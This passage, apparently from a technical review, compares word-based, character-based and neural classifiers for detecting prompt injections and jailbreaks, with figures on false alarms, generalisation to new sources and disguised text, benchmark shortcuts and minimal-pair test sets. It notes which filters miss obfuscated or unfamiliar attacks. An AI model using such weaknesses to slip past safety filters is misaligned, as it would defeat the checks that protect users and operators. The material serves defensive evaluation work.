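0.988 − 0.067 = (0.966 − 0.067) + (0.988 − 0.966) = 0.899 + 0.022

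Training on labelled data accounts for about 98% of the gain in F1. That share is inflated because Shire and Kim meant the patterns as a minimum standard, and a more serious set would have caught more than the 3.5% of attacks that these did. The rest of the gain is small but still matters to users, because DeBERTa wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 5.1% for the word classifier.

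The way the dataset was made may also have raised the scores. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every ordinary harmless prompt, but probably not the half of the attacks that came from public collections, so all three classifiers could have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style.

Classifiers built on embeddings still flagged many harmless prompts about security. Of the 872 such prompts from public conversations and instruction collections, the word classifier flagged 46.2% and DeBERTa 31.4%. No threshold brought any classifier's rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. The lowest rates at that F1 were similar, at 24.1% for the word classifier, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 22.6% for DeBERTa.

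Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 prompts the researchers had written, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. The added examples resembled the researchers' prompts more closely than the public ones, so the benefit depended on which labelled harmless texts the encoders were trained on.

An encoder's stored knowledge doesn't always help with unfamiliar subjects. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, while the word classifier caught 91.6%.

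### New sources and disguised text

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers on jailbreaks from sources left out of training. They trained support vector machines on words and on characters, and fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with an added classification layer, on the same data. The test set had 3,196 jailbreaks but only 100 harmless prompts. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

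| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, disguised text | Recall, new sources | False alarms, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.964 | 0.910 | 27.0% | 7 of 100 |
| Characters | 0.959 | 0.933 | 24.1% | 1 of 100 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.684 | 47.9% | 19 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.687 | 66.5% | 21 of 100 |

The four classifiers performed almost equally well on familiar sources. On new ones, the neural models caught far more jailbreaks but also flagged more harmless prompts, so part of their lead is due to the thresholds. Gemma's lead is probably too large for thresholds alone to explain. The word and character classifiers also made errors with high confidence. LightGBM, a decision-tree classifier on similar features, gave 72% of the new jailbreaks a score so low that a cascade would not have passed them to a second model.

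The classifiers ranked in the opposite order on disguised text. Altered spellings can split a word into unfamiliar tokens and change its embedding, but they leave many runs of characters intact. The word classifier's F1 of 0.910 is more surprising, and suggests that the disguises left many telltale words unchanged.

Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.981 on new sources for Mamba-130M, a small neural model. It had additional training data, so its score can't be compared directly with the others. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.985 on this test.

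Words and embeddings can also work better together than separately. *MIPIAD* (2026) tested classifiers on injected instructions in English and Bengali. A support vector machine using short character sequences had an F1 of 0.77, a neural classifier had 0.89, and a combination of the two had 0.92. Where scores are close, the choice may depend on cost. Majhi and colleagues estimate $0.17 per million requests for the word classifier and $7.68 for DeBERTa.

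### When the words give the label away

Wu and Wei found that the labels in many public test sets can be predicted from the words alone, so these sets can't measure what embeddings add. They checked this with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. On several sets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached a near-perfect AUROC after training on only 32 examples.

If a word classifier already has an AUROC of 0.99 on a test, embeddings can raise it by at most 0.01, even if they would help a great deal on harder text. A high score for an embedding classifier on the same test isn't evidence that embeddings help either, since the classifier may be using the same words.

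These shortcuts arise when developers collect harmful and harmless texts separately. Corll found that classifiers trained on loosely organised data gave weight to fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential". These words are common in attacks that try to extract hidden information, but they also appear in harmless questions about resetting a password.

Public collections also contain mislabelled and duplicated examples, which affect comparisons. Corll reviewed 167 examples removed from the Mirror data and found that 34.1% were requests for harmful content mislabelled as prompt injection. Early in the project, 18.6% of the test data also appeared in the training data of a comparison classifier. A classifier that uses character runs can easily memorise exact wording, so such duplicates could give it an unfair advantage.

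### Minimal pairs

Wu and Wei's own six datasets remove most of these clues by using minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Each dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

One pair contains the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version that ends in "United States Marine Corps". The false ending is correct for somebody else, so across the dataset neither ending has to indicate falsehood. A classifier that adds up separate weights for the name and the ending can't distinguish true combinations from false ones.

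The dataset on policy violations shows the limit more exactly. Each pair combines the same message with two different rules, only one of which it breaks. Suppose message 1 breaks rule A but not rule B, and message 2 breaks rule B but not rule A. A classifier that adds up word weights gives each combination the score

z = s(message) + s(rule) + b

To rank both pairs correctly, it needs

s(1) + s(A) > s(1) + s(B) and s(2) + s(B) > s(2) + s(A)

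The message scores cancel, which leaves s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(A), and no weights can satisfy both. An encoder or language model that processes the message and rule together can represent the combination, so a test like this can show an advantage that doesn't appear on ordinary benchmarks.

Pairing alone doesn't remove every clue from the words. If rule A appeared mostly in violations, a word classifier could do well by giving that rule's words a high weight, and the same could happen with words in the requests. Wu and Wei had the language model Claude rewrite each harmful request and produce a harmless version that shared as many words as possible. They tracked words that kept appearing on one side and had later pairs use them on the other. Broyde and Joshi's medical pairs show why this matters, since recall fell sharply once they banned telltale words.

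A language model's writing can leave subtler traces. Changing a few words to make a harmful request harmless may produce an odd sentence, and a classifier could learn to recognise the oddness. Matching the words doesn't prevent this. Training and test pairs made the same way would share the flaw, so a high score might not carry over to requests that people write themselves.

Developers also need to check what the label means. In Wu and Wei's prompt-injection dataset, both versions contain a request hidden in material such as an email or web page, and the label records whether that request is harmful. A classifier could score perfectly on this dataset and still fail to distinguish an email with a harmless injected instruction from an ordinary email.

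Minimal pairs are also much harder to classify than most real traffic, where few harmless messages differ from an attack by only a word or two. A word classifier that fails on the pairs could still be useful on a service whose users rarely discuss the same subjects as attackers.
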